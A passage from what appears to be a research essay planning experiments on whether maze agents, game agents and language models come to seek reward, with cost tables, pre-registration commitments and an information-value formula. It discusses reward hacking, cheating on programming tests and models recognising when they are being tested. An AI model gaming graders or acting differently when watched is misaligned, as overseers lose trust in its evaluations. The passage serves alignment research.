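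The old-text models are weak, though. The 1913 model answers 43 percent of the questions on an easy science test correctly, compared with 77 percent for a smaller modern model. Talkie's only correct programs are single lines or small changes to examples it has been shown, so the usual tests of cheating on programming tasks are too hard for it. Some later text also leaked into its training data, including information about the United Nations. And people wrote about prizes, bribes and examiners long before 1913, so even a model trained on perfectly filtered historical text would learn what it means to please a judge.

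A single filtered model is also only one observation. Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat their runs with different seeds. Pretraining 20 models with text about AI and 20 without would take 800,000 H100-hours and cost $2.3 million to $3.6 million.

A much cheaper design adds the text at the end of training. Tice and colleagues found that documents about AI changed their base models most when added late in training, including in a final stage of just 1 billion tokens. An experimenter could make 40 copies of the filtered model, then give 20 a final stage containing documents about reward-seeking AI and the other 20 a final stage containing matched documents on other subjects. At about 36 H100-hours per billion tokens (20,000/550), this would cost $4,100 to $6,500.

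All 40 copies would then go through the same reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues give no figures for this stage, but as an illustration, 1,000 updates on 512 answers of 1,000 tokens each would involve about half a billion tokens, or 19 H100-hours of training, per copy. If generating the answers took four times as long as training on them, this stage would cost another $10,500 to $16,800.

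| Experiment | GPU-hours | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Order of training in mazes, 60 agents | 120 | $340–$540 |
| Order of training in Craftax-Classic, 60 agents | 153 | $430–$690 |
| AI text added late, then reinforcement learning, 40 copies | 5,200 | $15,000–$23,000 |
| Pretraining 40 language models, without reinforcement learning | 800,000 | $2.3–$3.6 million |

If the copies without the added text still came to seek reward, that would be evidence against the claim that this behaviour depends on stereotypes about AI. If they did not, that would be weaker evidence for the claim, because they might not be capable enough to reason about a grader. Since all 40 copies share one pretraining run, either result would strictly apply only to that base model.

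### Control and relevance

The more an agent resembles the systems people worry about, the less an experimenter knows about what shaped it. In maze experiments, the experimenter chooses everything the agents see and every reward they get, but the agents still saw colours differently from the people who designed the objects. In Craftax-Classic, wood, stone, food and safety all correlate with reward in ways that nobody can fully list. A language model is trained on billions of documents in which people pursue goals, obey rules and cheat.

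Capable models can also recognize when they are being tested, as Højmark and colleagues found. A maze agent's choices are easier to interpret because it can't do this.

Some choices of model reduce the problem. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studies reward hacking in two small models whose developers had not trained them with reinforcement learning, so any cheating must come from the experiment's own training. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapts simple gridworlds, built for testing safety in reinforcement learning, so that language models can act in them. Experimenters could do the same with the two-colour mazes. They would control the rewards and the layout while testing a much more capable agent, though one that has already learned about mazes and cheese.

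### What each side should commit to beforehand

Even a well-designed experiment will settle little if the losing side can reinterpret the result. If an agent ignores both the cheese and the corner, a shard theorist can say that it valued some other feature. If it pursues only one of them, the theorist can say that it wasn't competent enough to pursue the other or that the other shard was inactive. Defenders of the rival accounts can reinterpret results in similar ways.

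| Later explanation of an unwelcome result | Commitment that would prevent it |
|---|---|
| The experimenter tested the wrong proxy | List the proxies and how often each went along with reward; test any later suggestion on newly trained agents |
| The agent wasn't competent enough | Set pass marks for navigation and planning, and apply them before anyone sees the choice tests |
| The agent didn't know what brought reward | Set a pass mark for learning which object currently brings reward |
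| The behaviour did or didn't come from a shard | Agree on a measurable definition of a shard |
| Heuristics can be as elaborate as that | State which behaviours would be too elaborate for plain heuristics |
| The effect was too small to matter, or the sample was too small | Set the smallest effect that matters, the number of agents and the analysis |
| The theory was never about agents like these | State which agents the claim covers |

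The definition of a shard matters most, because nobody has agreed on one. For the two-colour mazes, a workable definition might require that changing only the floor shifts an agent's choice between ring and cross by at least 15 points, that the agent accepts a detour of at least three steps to reach the object it prefers, and that it finds a near-shortest route when the walls move. Shard theorists could reject this definition before the experiment, but they would have to offer another that is just as easy to measure.

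Competence thresholds can bias the result. If agents with several values learn more slowly, a high threshold will exclude more of them. The experimenter should therefore also report the results for all agents and how many failed in each group.

Each side should also publish a probability for every possible outcome, so that anyone can calculate the likelihood ratio afterwards.

### Which experiments to run first

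Such probabilities also make it possible to compare experiments by price. If two accounts are equally likely beforehand and give an outcome probabilities $p$ and $q$, the expected information from the experiment is

$$I = H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2}$$

where $H(x) = -x\log_2 x - (1-x)\log_2(1-x)$. An experiment that is certain to settle the question is worth 1 bit. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, the expected information is 0.19 bits, and with 0.8 and 0.7 it is only 0.01. At $540, a maze experiment of the first kind costs about $2,800 per bit. Pretraining 40 language models would cost at least $2.3 million per bit even if it settled its question completely.

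The comparison is limited because a bit of information about mazes is not equivalent to one about language models. Repeating the maze experiment would soon teach us nothing new about either. Its low price therefore justifies starting with mazes, but not studying only mazes.

The best first tests rely on existing data and networks, which cost almost nothing to use. Researchers can check whether Brown and Young's agents, which were trained in opposite orders, ended up with different values. They can also place the maze-solving network on squares beyond the fork and see whether its preference reverses along the way.

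After that, researchers should run the order experiment in mazes, with a different floor colour in each stage. This tests path dependence and contextual activation together, and even a convincing negative result would cost less than $3,000. They should then run the mazes with a reward meter, which test whether agents pursue reward when they have never read about it.

Craftax-Classic should come after the mazes, even though it costs about as much, because a surprising result in a rich game has many more possible explanations. The maze experiments would also show which proxies and definitions work. If the maze agents keep several values, researchers can use the game to test whether more skilled agents do too.

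The experiment with late AI text should come after the maze experiments, because it costs about 30 times as much and its agents are harder to interpret. It doesn't depend on their results, so a group with enough money could run it at the same time. Pretraining many models from scratch makes sense only if the late-text experiment finds clear reward-seeking and the remaining dispute is whether that result depends on the one base model used.
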